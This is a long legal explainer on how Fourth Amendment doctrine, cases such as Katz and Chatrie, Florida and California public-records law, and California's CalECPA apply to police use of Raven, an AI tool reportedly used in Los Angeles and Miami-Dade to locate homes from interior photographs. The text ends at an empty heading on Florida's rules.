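# Police use of Raven in Los Angeles and Miami-Dade: warrants, oversight and the privacy of the home

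## What Raven is said to do, and the basic rules on police searches

Raven, an artificial intelligence (AI) tool, is publicly described as locating homes from photographs of their interiors. Police in Los Angeles and Miami-Dade County, Florida, reportedly use it, and that use became public in October 2026. The description doesn't cover how the tool reaches an answer or how often the answer is right.

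The Fourth Amendment is the main constitutional limit on police investigation in the United States. It forbids the government to unreasonably search or seize people or their homes, papers or belongings. It also sets conditions for a warrant, a judge's or magistrate's authorisation for a search. The Amendment binds city and county police as well as federal agents.

A hypothetical case, not drawn from any reported use of Raven, makes the rules easier to follow. Police have a photograph of a living room and want to find the home's address.

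### What counts as a search

The Fourth Amendment regulates searches, so the first question about any police technique is whether it counts as a search. For decades the answer depended on property rights. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), a closely divided Supreme Court held that wiretapping was not a search because the agents had neither trespassed nor taken a physical object. Under that rule, police use of the living-room photograph would hardly be open to challenge, since officers can study a picture without entering the room.

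The Supreme Court rejected that view in *Katz v. United States* (1967). Katz had been phoning betting information from a public telephone booth in Los Angeles to Miami and Boston. FBI agents had watched him long enough to know when he used the booth. They attached a listening and recording device to the outside and made six recordings of about three minutes each. The court of appeals found no violation because nobody had physically entered the booth. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places" and that it made no difference that the device never went through the wall.

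The government had pointed out that Katz was visible through the booth's glass. The Supreme Court replied that he had shut out "the uninvited ear", and that his words remained private even though he could be seen. So a person can expose one thing without exposing everything connected with it, which is a useful distinction when considering photographs. But the Court also wrote that what someone "knowingly exposes to the public, even in his own home or office" gets no protection, and a picture posted for all to see seems to fit that description.

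Courts now use a test from Justice John Marshall Harlan's separate opinion in *Katz*. A person must have shown an actual expectation of privacy, and society must accept that expectation as reasonable. Harlan gave the example of the home, where people expect privacy for most purposes, though not for things they leave in the plain view of outsiders. The living room in the hypothetical is among the most private of places. Whether the photograph is private depends on who took it and who has seen it. It is harder to decide whether the address stays private when the photograph does not, and Harlan's test alone is not enough to decide it.

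Justice Neil Gorsuch criticized the *Katz* test in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a Supreme Court case about phone-location records. He objected that the test has no basis in the Constitution's text, and that nobody knows whether it concerns the privacy people do expect or the privacy they should expect. He would ask instead whether the government had searched a person's own papers or effects. The majority answered that the Court had applied *Katz* for some 60 years, though it described the test as a matter of "guideposts" more than fixed rules. Gorsuch's complaint has some force for a new tool, because a detective who wants to know in advance whether a technique is a search must rely on guideposts that may conflict.

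The majority in *Chatrie* repeated that whether something is a search does not depend on what it finds, since an officer cannot know the result beforehand. If running a photograph through Raven is a search, it is still a search when the tool produces nothing useful, and finding the correct address would not make an unlawful search lawful.

If police conduct is not a search or a seizure, the Fourth Amendment requires no warrant and no particular level of suspicion, although other laws or a department's own rules may still restrict the officers. The Amendment also does not apply to private people. In *Katz*, the Court left the right "to be let alone by other people" largely to state law, so a stalker who worked out a stranger's address from a picture of her kitchen might commit a crime but would not violate the Fourth Amendment.

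### Information in other people's hands

Photographs usually end up on company servers and friends' phones, which brings in the third-party doctrine, the rule that people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to others. The doctrine comes from two Supreme Court cases. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the cheques and deposit slips his bank kept, because he had taken the risk that the bank would pass them on. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it applied the same reasoning to the numbers a telephone subscriber had dialled.

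Applied in full, the third-party doctrine would let police collect almost any stored photograph from the company that stores it without Fourth Amendment limits. The Court has limited the doctrine, declining in 2018 and again in *Chatrie* to apply it to phone-location records. Gorsuch considers the whole doctrine indefensible. He doubts that most Americans think they have no privacy in records held by their banks, pharmacists or doctors.

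### Warrants, probable cause and particularity

A search must be reasonable, which generally means that officers looking for evidence of a crime must get a warrant first. In *Katz*, the FBI agents had strong grounds for suspecting Katz, recorded only during the few minutes when he used the booth, and did not listen on the one occasion when the device picked up somebody else. The Supreme Court accepted all this, and accepted that a magistrate could have authorised exactly what they did. It still threw out the conviction, because the agents had set the limits on the search themselves instead of having a judicial officer set them. Searches without prior approval are "per se unreasonable", with a few established exceptions. A police department's internal policy on a tool, however careful, therefore cannot replace a warrant where the Amendment requires one.

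A magistrate may issue a warrant only on probable cause, which means enough factual grounds to believe that the search will find evidence of a crime. This standard is usually described as a "fair probability". The Supreme Court explained in *Chatrie* that officers must show this probability both that the place contains what they are looking for and that finding it would help to catch or convict an offender.

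In the living-room case, the photograph can support one of those two showings without the other. If it shows stolen paintings on the wall, it is good evidence that the paintings would help to convict someone, but a person looking at it may see nothing that identifies the building. The link to an address then has to come from a tool, ordinary police work or both.

Particularity is the rule that a warrant must state specifically what officers may search and seize. It exists to prevent exploratory rummaging. Judges applying it usually consider how large an area and how long a period the search covers, and in surveillance cases they also consider the technology. A warrant for "the home in this photograph", with nothing more to identify the building, would almost certainly fail. An address therefore matters a great deal to investigators, because without one they may know what they want to seize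 but be unable to ask a magistrate for a warrant.

### Consent and emergencies

Consent is the simplest exception to the warrant requirement. A search satisfies the Fourth Amendment if the person concerned agrees to it. The Court observed in *Katz* that consent cannot justify covert surveillance, which works only if the suspect is unaware of it. In the hypothetical, consent could still matter at the beginning, if a victim willingly hands over her own photograph, and at the end, if whoever lives at the address lets the officers in.

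The Supreme Court considered the emergency exception again in January 2026, in *Case v. Montana* (2026). A woman in Montana called the police after her former boyfriend, William Case, told her by phone that he was going to kill himself and she heard a click, a pop and then nothing. Through the windows of his home, officers saw an empty holster and what they took to be a suicide note. They entered without a warrant about 40 minutes after arriving. Case threw open a closet curtain while holding what looked like a gun, and an officer shot and wounded him.

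The Court unanimously upheld the entry. To enter a home without a warrant, officers need an "objectively reasonable basis" for thinking that a person there is badly hurt or about to be. They do not need probable cause, which the Court regards as a standard for criminal investigations, but the lower level of suspicion that justifies a brief street stop is not enough. Once inside, they may search no further than the emergency and their own safety reasonably require. Justice Sonia Sotomayor added a warning that the arrival of police can make matters worse for a person in a mental-health crisis.

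A photograph might supply the basis for such an entry if it showed someone in immediate danger. The Montana officers knew which house they were at, but officers who had only a photograph and an address computed by a program would also need reason to believe that the danger was in that house. The decision in *Case* gives no guidance on how far the computed address could provide that reason.

### The exclusionary rule and good faith

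When police break these rules, the usual remedy in a criminal trial is the exclusionary rule, under which the court keeps out the evidence they obtained. The Supreme Court created a large exception to the rule in *United States v. Leon* (1984).

*Leon* began in Burbank, in Los Angeles County. In 1981 an informant of unproven reliability told police that two people were selling drugs from their home, though the sale he had witnessed was about five months old. Officers watched the house and several other places, obtained a warrant from a state judge to search three residences and a number of cars, and found large quantities of drugs. A federal trial judge later ruled that the affidavit, the sworn statement behind the warrant, had not shown probable cause. But he had no doubt that the officer who wrote it had acted in good faith, since the officer had consulted three prosecutors before going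 to the state judge.

By six votes to three, the Supreme Court allowed the prosecution to use such evidence. Justice Byron White reasoned that nothing in the Fourth Amendment's text forbids the use of unlawfully obtained evidence, and that judges had created the exclusionary rule to deter police misconduct. An officer who reasonably relies on a warrant has done what the law asks. If the magistrate made the mistake, punishing the officer for it deters nobody. The Supreme Court left four situations in which courts should still exclude the evidence despite the warrant:

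- the officer misled the magistrate with statements that the officer knew were false, or made with reckless disregard for the truth;
- the magistrate gave up any pretence of neutrality;
- the affidavit was so thin that no reasonable officer could have believed in probable cause;
- the warrant was so plainly defective, for instance in failing to specify the place, that officers could not reasonably have thought it valid.

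If an officer knowingly exaggerated to a magistrate how reliable an AI-generated address was, a court would probably suppress the evidence on the false-statement ground, at least if the magistrate would not have issued the warrant otherwise. The evidence would probably be admissible if the officer had described the tool honestly and got the warrant, even if a later court thought the magistrate should have refused. So *Leon* gives police a practical reason to seek a warrant when the law is unsettled.

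It also means that a defendant can show that a search was unconstitutional and still lose the case. The trial judge in *Chatrie* found that the warrant "plainly violates" the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence. Excluding evidence also doesn't help people who never face charges, such as the occupants of a house that officers searched by mistake.

Fourth Amendment rights are also personal, so a defendant can't challenge a search that violated only someone else's privacy. In *Leon*, police found much of the drugs in a condominium, but none of the defendants could challenge that search because none had established a legitimate expectation of privacy there. Similarly, if a photograph on a friend's phone shows someone's living room, the friend may be the only one who can object to the search of the phone.

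### Four decisions about one photograph

In the living-room case, a detective gives a picture to a program and reads off an address. Legally, this involves four decisions, and getting one right does not excuse a mistake in another.

Police first have to obtain the photograph. They might copy it from a public post, accept it from a witness, find it on a phone they have seized or demand it from a company. Whether they need a warrant depends on how they obtain it.

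Analysing the photograph is a separate matter, because officers may hold a picture lawfully and still use it to learn something its subject never meant to reveal. A detective who recognises the view from the window is not conducting a search. It is open to argument whether the same is true when a program supplies the address, and much of that argument starts from *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), in which the Court held that using a thermal imager to detect heat coming from a home was a search.

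A warrant governs one search in one investigation, while approval of the tool applies to every photograph police later use it on. Usually no magistrate takes part in that approval. Whoever gives it, whether a police chief, a purchasing office or an elected council, decides which officers may use the tool, for what kinds of crime, and who reviews the records afterwards.

Finally, officers act on the result. They might only look up the owner of the address, or they might break down the door. The law presumes that they need a warrant to enter a home. A cautious department would treat the address as a lead to investigate, not as proof, and would base its case for probable cause on what the investigation found. If officers instead apply for a warrant based only on the tool's answer, the magistrate has to decide whether that answer establishes a fair probability that the living room is at that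 address.

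## What is on record about the purchases, the use and the public reaction

Very little about either agency's use of Raven is firmly established. The public description doesn't specify who made the October 2026 disclosure, or whether the evidence was a contract, an official statement or a reporter's inference. It also omits the purchase date, the price, the contract route, the unit that runs the tool, the crimes officers use it for, the number of queries, any internal rules, and any arrest or rescue that followed.

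Los Angeles and Miami-Dade each have more than one police agency. "Police in Los Angeles" most naturally means the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD), which is headed by a board of five civilians, according to the LAPD's *Function and Role of the Board of Police Commissioners*. But the county sheriff also has a large force in the area. In Miami-Dade, the agency involved may depend on the date, because an independent elected sheriff took over most of the county police department on January 7, 2025, according to Miami-Dade County's *Constitutional Offices* page. The county department would have made any purchase before then, and the sheriff any later one. Several cities inside the county also have their own police.

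It is unclear whether either agency bought Raven. Officers can try software for free or borrow another agency's account, and neither arrangement necessarily produces an invoice. An invoice would show that an agency paid, but not that anyone ran a query. Until a contract or payment record turns up, "use" is a safer word than "purchase".

The public reaction is also thinly documented. TechRadar, a technology news site, and *The Nation*, a political magazine, reportedly covered warrants, oversight and the privacy of the home. Their specific arguments are unconfirmed, as are the names of any privacy advocates who objected and any replies from the police or the vendor. Attributing a particular criticism or defence to any of them would require checking the original source.

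The case for such a tool is easy to see even without a police statement. If a picture shows a captive child and the room is the only clue, a correct address could end the search. The worry is that the same query would work on a picture of anyone's living room, including that of a person with no connection to a crime. The crimes involved, the number of queries and the rules are not known, so it is unclear which of these better describes the actual use.

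Public records could supply many of the missing details. Florida and California both give anyone a right to inspect government records, and both make exceptions for police work. The exceptions differ enough that the same kind of document might be open in Miami-Dade and closed in Los Angeles.

### What Florida law would open

The Florida Senate's *Chapter 119 Public Records* (2025) defines a public record as nearly any material, in any physical form, that an agency makes or receives in the course of official business. That would include a contract for Raven, an invoice, emails with the vendor about a free trial, or an audit log showing who ran each query, when, and for what stated reason. An agency's use of proprietary software must not reduce the public's right to inspect records, though trade-secret law and the statute's exemptions still apply.

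The vendor may hold the log. In Florida, an agency's contract with a company that provides services on its behalf must require the company to keep the public records the work calls for and to hand them over when the agency asks. A member of the public applies to the agency, which must pass the request to the contractor at once if the agency doesn't have the records. A company that only licenses software might argue that it supplies a product and doesn't act on the agency's behalf. The contract's wording would matter a good deal in that dispute.

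The most obvious obstacle is an exemption, with no time limit, for "any information revealing surveillance techniques or procedures or personnel". The sheriff's office could argue that almost everything about Raven is exempt, including the instructions officers receive. That argument looks weaker for a contract's price or date, since neither reveals how officers use the tool, and weaker still for the tool's basic purpose, which is already public.

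An agency that relies on an exemption must black out the exempt part of the record, release the rest and cite the statute. It must also explain its reasons in writing if the requester asks. If the requester sues over the surveillance exemption, a judge must privately examine the disputed record and order its release if the exemption doesn't apply. A request is therefore worth filing even if the agency seems likely to resist.

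A separate rule for case records exempts criminal investigative information while it is "active", meaning that police reasonably expect the investigation to lead to an arrest or prosecution in the foreseeable future, or that a related prosecution or appeal is pending. The exemption then lapses, so a Raven result in a closed case might become available unless the surveillance exemption also covered it. Some facts are generally public from the start, including the nature and location of a reported crime, the name of a person arrested and the charge. These facts would not show that Raven had contributed to an arrest.

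Rescues would be harder to verify because Florida keeps confidential any information that identifies a victim of child abuse or of a sexual offence. If the sheriff's office said that the tool had helped find such a victim, outsiders probably couldn't check the case. The office could still publish the number of rescues and the total number of queries without naming anyone. Readers could then work out how often a query led to a rescue, whether one time in ten or one in ten thousand.

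The exemptions from public disclosure don't prevent the state's Auditor General or a county's internal auditor from seeing records if they certify in writing that they need them for an authorised audit, but they must keep the exempt material confidential. An audit could therefore examine individual queries that a journalist would not see.

The Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office publishes contact details for its public records custodian, who receives records requests. If Miami-Dade got the tool before January 2025, it would be sensible to ask the county as well, since its old police department might have signed the contract.

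### What California law would open

*California § 7922.525* (Counsel Stack, 2026) similarly lets every person inspect any public record unless the law provides otherwise, and it requires an agency to release whatever remains after removing the exempt parts. The main police exemption, *California § 7923.600* (Counsel Stack, 2026), covers records of investigations, intelligence information and security procedures, along with investigatory files.

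The courts have read part of the exemption for police records more narrowly than its wording suggests. The First Amendment Coalition's *California Public Records Act*, an explainer from a group that promotes open government, cites a 2017 decision limiting "records of investigations" to those that police generate in "a targeted inquiry into any particular crime or crimes". A contract for Raven, a price quotation or a general policy on its use would ordinarily fall outside that phrase, because such documents are not written as part of an investigation into a particular crime.

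The LAPD might still withhold parts of these records. Its guide for requesters, *California Public Records Act*, lists information that may disclose investigative techniques among the things the department will probably redact. A manual explaining which photographs work best with Raven would be an obvious candidate for redaction. A purchase order showing only the vendor, date and amount would be much harder to withhold on that ground.

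A query that a detective ran on a photograph from a case belongs to a targeted inquiry, so the exemption for investigatory records very probably applies, and in California it is generally permanent. The First Amendment Coalition notes that investigatory records usually stay exempt after the investigation closes, and that an innocuous document can become exempt because police have put it in an investigatory file. The California Supreme Court gave the examples of a business card that might reveal an informant and transport receipts that might show which clues police had checked. By the same reasoning, a photograph that was once public could be exempt as part of a case file, because its presence there would show what detectives were looking at.

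The exemption doesn't protect documents that a district attorney has publicly filed. If a prosecutor mentioned Raven in a court filing, the public could learn of its part in a case even if the LAPD's own file stayed closed. If the prosecutor wrote only that "investigators identified the residence", readers couldn't tell whether police had used Raven.

The number of queries may also be difficult to obtain because, as the LAPD points out, California's law doesn't require an agency to create a list or report to answer a records request. If the department hasn't counted its Raven queries, it can decline to do so. A requester would do better to ask for documents that probably exist already, such as the vendor's usage statements, invoices that charge by the query, or an audit log with the case details removed. Florida's statute likewise lets an agency compile new information for a fee but doesn't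 require it to.

### Delays at the LAPD

People with a legal right to a public record may still wait a long time for it. California agencies must respond to a request within 10 days and can take 14 more, but they generally face no fixed deadline for handing over the documents. The *Investigations Newsletter* of L.A. TACO, a local news outlet, reported in 2026 that the LAPD had received more than 8,000 requests the year before, up from about 3,600 in 2020. The staff handling them had shrunk from 27 in 2021 to 18.

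William Gude, a critic of the department, told the Police Commission that the system was slow "by design". He had been waiting since 2021 for the rest of the records he had requested on officers in one bureau. The outlet's reporter had asked in 2020 for body-camera footage of a fatal police shooting and had received none.

LAPD officials instead blamed short staffing, overly broad requests and outdated technology. They said staff sometimes had to review thousands of records for a single request. The department had asked to double the staff doing this work but was waiting for approval to hire. The staffing figures support at least part of this explanation but don't rule out Gude's. Commissioner Jeff Skobin said he wasn't faulting the staff's effort, but pointed out that the city had repeatedly lost lawsuits over withheld records and could have spent the money on more staff.

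The complaint about broad requests is worth taking seriously. A request for "all records about AI" would give the department an easy reason to delay. A request that named Raven and asked for the contract, the invoices and any written policy would leave far less to search and review, although even that could take a long time at the pace L.A. TACO described.

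## When police need a warrant to obtain a photograph

Whether police need a warrant to obtain the living-room picture depends mainly on where they find it. The Fourth Amendment gives the most protection to a picture on a seized phone and the least to one on a public web page. Pictures in cloud storage or in a friends-only post fall in between. California adds detailed rules, while Florida mostly follows federal law.

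### A photograph on a seized phone

The law on phones is the closest to settled. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court held that officers need a warrant to search a phone they take from someone they arrest, although they can search the same person's handbag without one. The justices cited the "vast quantities of personal information" on a phone. Police who lawfully hold a suspect's phone therefore need a warrant to look through its photographs, unless the owner consents or there is an emergency.

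The rules are less clear for pictures unrelated to the warrant. Officers looking for messages about a drug sale may find a photograph of a stranger's living room and wonder where it is. Federal courts have disagreed about how far police may use such material. California addresses the problem by statute.

### A photograph held by a cloud company

Phones often copy their owners' pictures to a company's servers, so police can sometimes demand the pictures from the company instead of searching the phone. The leading case on such demands, *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), was about location records, but much of its reasoning also applies to photographs.

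At about 4:50 p.m. on May 20, 2019, an armed man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, and left on foot with $195,000. Police learned from witnesses and camera footage that he had approached from the corner of a church next door, apparently talking on a phone. Unable to find out more, they asked a magistrate on June 14 for a geofence warrant, which orders a company to disclose which phones were in a given area at a given time. They drew a circle with a 150-metre radius around the credit union and directed the warrant to Google, whose Location History feature recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres.

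The disclosure had three steps:

1. Google gave police anonymous location records for every phone inside the circle between 4:20 and 5:20 p.m., which covered 19 users.
2. Police narrowed the list to nine, and Google supplied those users' movements between 3:50 and 5:50 p.m., inside and outside the circle.
3. Police narrowed the list to three, and Google identified them.

One of the three was Okello Chatrie. His phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed towards a residential area right after it. Federal prosecutors charged him, and he asked the trial court to exclude the location data. The Supreme Court eventually agreed to decide whether police had violated the Fourth Amendment, but not whether the good-faith exception allowed the evidence to be used anyway. On June 29, 2026, it held 6–3 that police had conducted a search when they acquired the data. Justice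 Elena Kagan wrote for five justices, and Gorsuch agreed for different reasons.

Kagan built on *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which police investigating a string of shop robberies had obtained a known suspect's phone-mast records without a warrant. The Court held that collecting seven days of such records was a search. Before the digital age, police could rarely follow anyone for long, so people reasonably expected that nobody was logging all their movements. Google's Location History was more revealing than the records in *Carpenter*, which had placed the suspect within an area of at least an eighth of a square mile about 101 times a day. Google typically logged a phone's location 720 times a day and could estimate which floor of a building it was on.

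#### Two hours of data

The government argued that collecting only two hours of data was not a search. *Carpenter* had left open whether police could freely collect less than a week's worth, and in 1983 the Court had allowed officers to follow a car for several hours with a radio beeper.

Kagan answered that a single trip to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer can be as private as a long pattern of movements. She also rejected the idea that a search begins only once police have collected enough information, noting that the FBI had recorded just 18 minutes of Katz's calls. Since Google kept a complete record, the police could pick out exactly the two hours they wanted, which was convenient for them and hardly limited their power. The beeper case didn't help the government either, because the car had stayed on public roads, while a phone goes indoors with its owner.

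If a court applied this reasoning to pictures, police couldn't avoid the Fourth Amendment by asking a company for one photograph instead of a whole album.

#### The choice to use Google

The government also invoked the third-party doctrine, arguing that people who turned on Google's Location History had chosen to share their movements. The feature was optional, and only about a third of Google account holders had turned it on.

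Kagan doubted that this was much of a choice. Google repeatedly prompted people to turn the feature on and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" otherwise. The prompt didn't explain how often or how precisely Google would record their location. Her broader answer, which matters more for photographs, was that almost everything people do on a smartphone involves opting in to something. One of her examples was uploading a picture to Google Photos. In her view, people who use their phones in the ordinary way are not sharing information in the normal sense of "wanting a third party to see or use it".

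#### What the other justices thought

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, agreed with Kagan but would also have held that the search was unlawful, at least in its second and third steps. The warrant set no criteria for narrowing the list. Officers had first asked for the fuller data and account details of all 19 users, and cut the number only because Google insisted. Even the shorter list of nine included three people whose records showed trips to and from homes, a school and a hospital. Jackson thought a magistrate should have made these decisions.

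Gorsuch would have treated the location records as Chatrie's property. Google called them the user's information in its own agreement, and Chatrie could edit, export or delete them. Gorsuch compared this to handing car keys to a valet, who may park the car but doesn't own it. This approach suits photographs at least as well as location logs, since a picture someone took and stored is an obvious candidate for "papers" or "effects". But it would protect the picture's owner, so if a dinner guest photographed the living room and kept the image in her own account, the person who lives there would struggle to claim it.

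Justice Samuel Alito dissented, with Justices Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett each joining part of his opinion. He thought the Court should not have taken the case, because the good-faith exception would almost certainly decide it and because Google had already changed its system. Since July 2025 Google has kept Location History on users' devices, so it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. On the main question, Alito considered the records no different from bank records, because Chatrie had given Google his location in exchange for a service and Google used it for its own business, including advertising. He read *Carpenter* as a narrow decision about long, comprehensive records that nobody with a phone can avoid creating.

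He also asked what principle could protect location data but not bank records, which can reveal visits to a psychiatrist or donations to a political group. The majority had no very satisfying reply beyond *Carpenter*'s view that location records reveal more and that people don't really choose to share them. The objection is weaker for photographs, because a bank creates its own record of a customer's transactions, whereas a storage company keeps a picture that the customer made. Alito himself stressed that Google was "no neutral custodian" of Chatrie's location, but a company that only stores someone's photographs looks much more like a neutral custodian.

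Barrett wrote a short separate dissent. She accepted *Carpenter* and did not object to the Court hearing the case, but she agreed with Alito that Chatrie could not reasonably expect privacy here because he had chosen to let Google record where he went in public.

#### What went back to the lower court

The Supreme Court sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, without deciding whether the warrant was valid. The Fourth Circuit will consider whether each of the three steps had probable cause and enough particularity, and it can also reconsider the good-faith exception. According to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), the exception will almost certainly apply, and the Supreme Court's ruling will probably not help Chatrie himself.

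When police know whose account they want, a warrant can name it. But if they have only a picture of a room, they might ask a company to search every customer's photographs for matches. This would raise the same difficulty as the geofence, because almost all the customers would have no connection with the crime. It is not yet clear whether any warrant could authorise such a search.

### How far the ruling protects stored photographs

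Kagan compared Location History to "other private materials", and gave emails, documents, photographs and calendars as examples. She wrote that a user reasonably regards these as his own, even when they are on Google's servers, and reasonably expects the government not to look at them. Kagan was using photographs as the familiar case and arguing that location records resembled them, which makes little sense unless stored photographs are already protected. A lower court could say that the comparison isn't binding in a case about photographs because it was a step in an argument about location, but that would be a strained reading.

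Lawyers differ in how confidently they read the passage. *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, treats it as groundwork for protecting a broad range of stored personal data, but cautions that other kinds of data might not qualify. The note adds that a statute already requires a warrant for stored content. A detective who wants the pictures in a private account should therefore expect to need a warrant, however courts interpret Kagan's comparison.

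The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that supported Chatrie, reads the decision more broadly. It expects the ruling to affect many kinds of app data, even when users have accepted a company's terms. But it also notes that data brokers collect location records from apps and provide them to police. *Chatrie* was about information that police had demanded under a warrant, and the Court did not decide whether police may buy similar information.

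Other privacy groups also welcomed the ruling but doubted that it would be enough. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation whose lawyers had also filed a brief in the case, warned that police would try similar searches of data held by other companies. EPIC (2026), a privacy research centre, called on policymakers to set clear rules, and the Policing Project (2026) urged lawmakers to act. These groups have long campaigned for tighter limits, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of how far courts will extend the decision. Their calls for legislation are more informative, because they suggest the groups don't expect judges to settle everything.

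#### Terms of service and the *Lowers* case

Cloud companies usually warn customers that they may scan files for illegal content. Some courts have held that this warning can end a customer's reasonable expectation of privacy altogether. In March 2026, three months before *Chatrie*, the Fourth Circuit rejected that view in a case about Google Drive, Google's file-storage service. It accepted that Google's warning reduced the customer's expectation of privacy, but held that the Fourth Amendment still protected him.

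A user uploaded 156 files in 2019. Google's software matched all of them to images that its staff had identified as apparent child sexual abuse material. A Google employee opened 31 of the files, and the company sent all 156 in a report to a national clearing house, which forwarded it to police. A detective in Virginia then opened, without a warrant, at least three files that nobody at Google or the clearing house had looked at.

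Judge Thacker (2026), in *United States v. Lowers*, held that this was an unlawful search. She compared the account to a hotel room, where guests know the housekeeper has a key but don't expect the police to walk in and search. She also compared an unopened file to a sealed envelope, which officers may seize with probable cause but may not open without a warrant. The court upheld the conviction anyway, because the crucial evidence came to light months later, after several other events, including searches and an interview the defendant had agreed to.

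*Lowers* strongly supports a customer who keeps ordinary photographs in a private account. Courts remain divided about whether an automatic match to a known illegal image removes the need for a warrant. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, agrees with Thacker that it doesn't, while the Fifth and Sixth Circuits disagree. In two recent cases, Wisconsin's highest court avoided the wider question of privacy in online accounts, Courthouse News reported.

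#### A contrary approach in Pennsylvania

In December 2025, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court took a much narrower view of digital privacy in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*. According to Bloomberg Law's *Pennsylvania Allows Warrantless Use of Google Searches on Person* (2025), police investigating a sexual assault got a warrant for the records of everyone who had searched Google for the victim's name or address in the week before the attack. The results led them to John Kurtz, whom a jury later convicted of that assault and others.

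The lead opinion concluded that Kurtz had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his searches, so he had no constitutional ground for objecting. Kim explains in *No Reasonable Expectation of Privacy in Unprotected Google Searches* that the opinion applied the third-party doctrine because using the internet is voluntary, whereas carrying a phone generates location records whether the owner likes it or not. Donohue (2025) dissented in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* and would have recognised an expectation of privacy in using a search engine.

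After *Chatrie*, it is much harder to argue that police can obtain cloud photographs without a warrant because nobody has to upload them. A court might draw that argument from the lead opinion in *Kurtz*, but Kagan refused to separate carrying a phone from using what is on it. *Kurtz* may still survive for search terms. Alito thought that search histories remain squarely within the third-party doctrine, and a person who types a query wants Google to read it and return an answer. Someone who backs up pictures of a living room usually wants the company only to keep them safe.

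### A post shared with a limited group

If someone posts a picture that forty friends can see and one of them shows it to a detective, the police generally need no warrant. The Supreme Court has long held that people who confide in others take the risk that those others will talk to the police, and *Chatrie* did not change this. The person who posted the picture wanted her friends to see it, so it is hard to argue that she had not truly shared it with them.

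When a private person searches something and passes it to the police, officers without a warrant may generally look only at what that person has already seen. Thacker illustrated this with a 1980 Supreme Court case in which a carrier delivered boxes of obscene films to the wrong address. The recipient opened the boxes and held a film up to the light, but couldn't make out what was on it. FBI agents then watched the films on a projector without a warrant, and the Court held that this went beyond the recipient's search. So if a friend forwards one picture to the police, they generally still need a warrant to open a folder of pictures that she never looked at.

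Police might also join the group under a false name. Older decisions about undercover agents favour the police, because a person who confides in an agent has chosen to do so, even if deceived about who the agent is. But the Supreme Court has not ruled on fake social-media accounts, and the older decisions were made when an undercover officer had to spend hours with a suspect to learn much, whereas an officer whose friend request is accepted may get access to ten years of photographs in a minute.

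If nobody in the group cooperates and police demand the photograph from the company instead, they should expect to need a warrant because the content is private. The number of friends who can see the photograph could then matter. A picture that forty people can see still looks private, but the argument for privacy weakens as the audience grows, and the Supreme Court has never said how large a group must be to count as the public.

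### A public post

Police do not need a warrant to look at a photograph that anyone can open. The rule comes from *Katz*, which denied Fourth Amendment protection to what a person knowingly exposes to the public, and lower courts have readily applied it to public web pages.

Kagan's remark about photographs doesn't change the position on public posts, because she was describing material that a person keeps on a company's servers for his own use and expects the government not to see. A user may still think of a public post as his own, but he has invited strangers to look at it. That distinguishes it from the location records in *Chatrie*, which were protected partly because their owner had not really shared them.

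The best counter-argument comes from *Carpenter*, in which the Court protected a record of a person's movements even though many of them took place in public. No passer-by could have compiled the whole record. A defendant might say the same about software that gathers every public picture a person has posted in a decade and works out where she has lived. The argument has some force against collection on that scale, but much less against a detective who saves one picture from one page.

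Someone other than the resident, such as a former partner or an estate agent, may have posted the photograph of a room publicly. Even if the resident never chose to expose anything, police need no warrant to view the page, because a private person's disclosure doesn't violate the Fourth Amendment. The resident may have a claim under other law against whoever posted it.

### California's statute

The California Legislature's *SB 178* (2015) put many of these rules into law by creating the California Electronic Communications Privacy Act (CalECPA). The act binds state and local agencies, including the LAPD and the Los Angeles County sheriff, but not the FBI. The details here come from the 2015 text, which the legislature has since amended.

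Under CalECPA, police investigating a crime generally need a warrant or a wiretap order to search a phone or other device, or to make a company hand over information about electronic communications, including images. The warrant must specify the time period and, where reasonable, the people or accounts, the apps and the types of information it covers. Officers must seal anything unrelated to the warrant's purpose, and they can't review or use it without another court order. A detective who finds a photograph of a stranger's living room while looking for drug messages would therefore need another order before giving it to Raven, unless the photograph had some bearing on the drug case.

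There are several exceptions:

- **Consent.** Police may search a device if the person entitled to possess it agrees. They also have consent to see a communication if they are among its intended audience, even if the sender doesn't know that one of the recipients is a police officer. The act therefore seems to leave room for undercover accounts.
- **Emergencies.** Officers may search a device without a warrant if they believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. They must apply to a court within three days, and if the judge finds there was no emergency, they must destroy what they obtained.
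- **Lost devices.** Police may look through a phone they believe to be lost, stolen or abandoned, but only to identify or contact its owner. Using a photograph of the owner's living room to find the address would arguably qualify.
- **Voluntary disclosure.** A company may volunteer information if no other law forbids it. Police must generally destroy it within 90 days unless the sender or recipient consents or a court lets them keep it.

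The act also leaves out subscriber information, which includes the name and street address a customer gave when opening an account. Police can get this with a subpoena, which usually doesn't require probable cause. So if a photograph came from an identifiable account, a detective might get an address from the company without using an AI tool. But the address could be out of date or false, or the customer may never have given one. Police generally need a warrant for more revealing details, such as the sender's location or the device's internet address.

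CalECPA's remedies are stronger than those of many privacy laws. A defendant can ask the court to exclude evidence that police obtained in violation of the act, even if they complied with the Fourth Amendment. The legislature needed a two-thirds majority to pass this rule, because California's constitution otherwise makes relevant evidence admissible. The state attorney general can sue an agency to make it comply. A person whose information police have targeted can ask the court to cancel the warrant or order police to destroy the data. The 2015 text doesn't expressly let that person sue for damages.

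Police must also notify the target when they carry out the warrant, though a judge can delay the notice for renewable periods of up to 90 days. If they have no identified target, as might happen when they have only a picture of a room, they must report the warrant to the state Department of Justice, which publishes the report with names removed if necessary. These reports could show what kind of investigation led police to demand photographs, but police don't have to disclose in them any tool they later used on the photographs.

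### The rules in Florida

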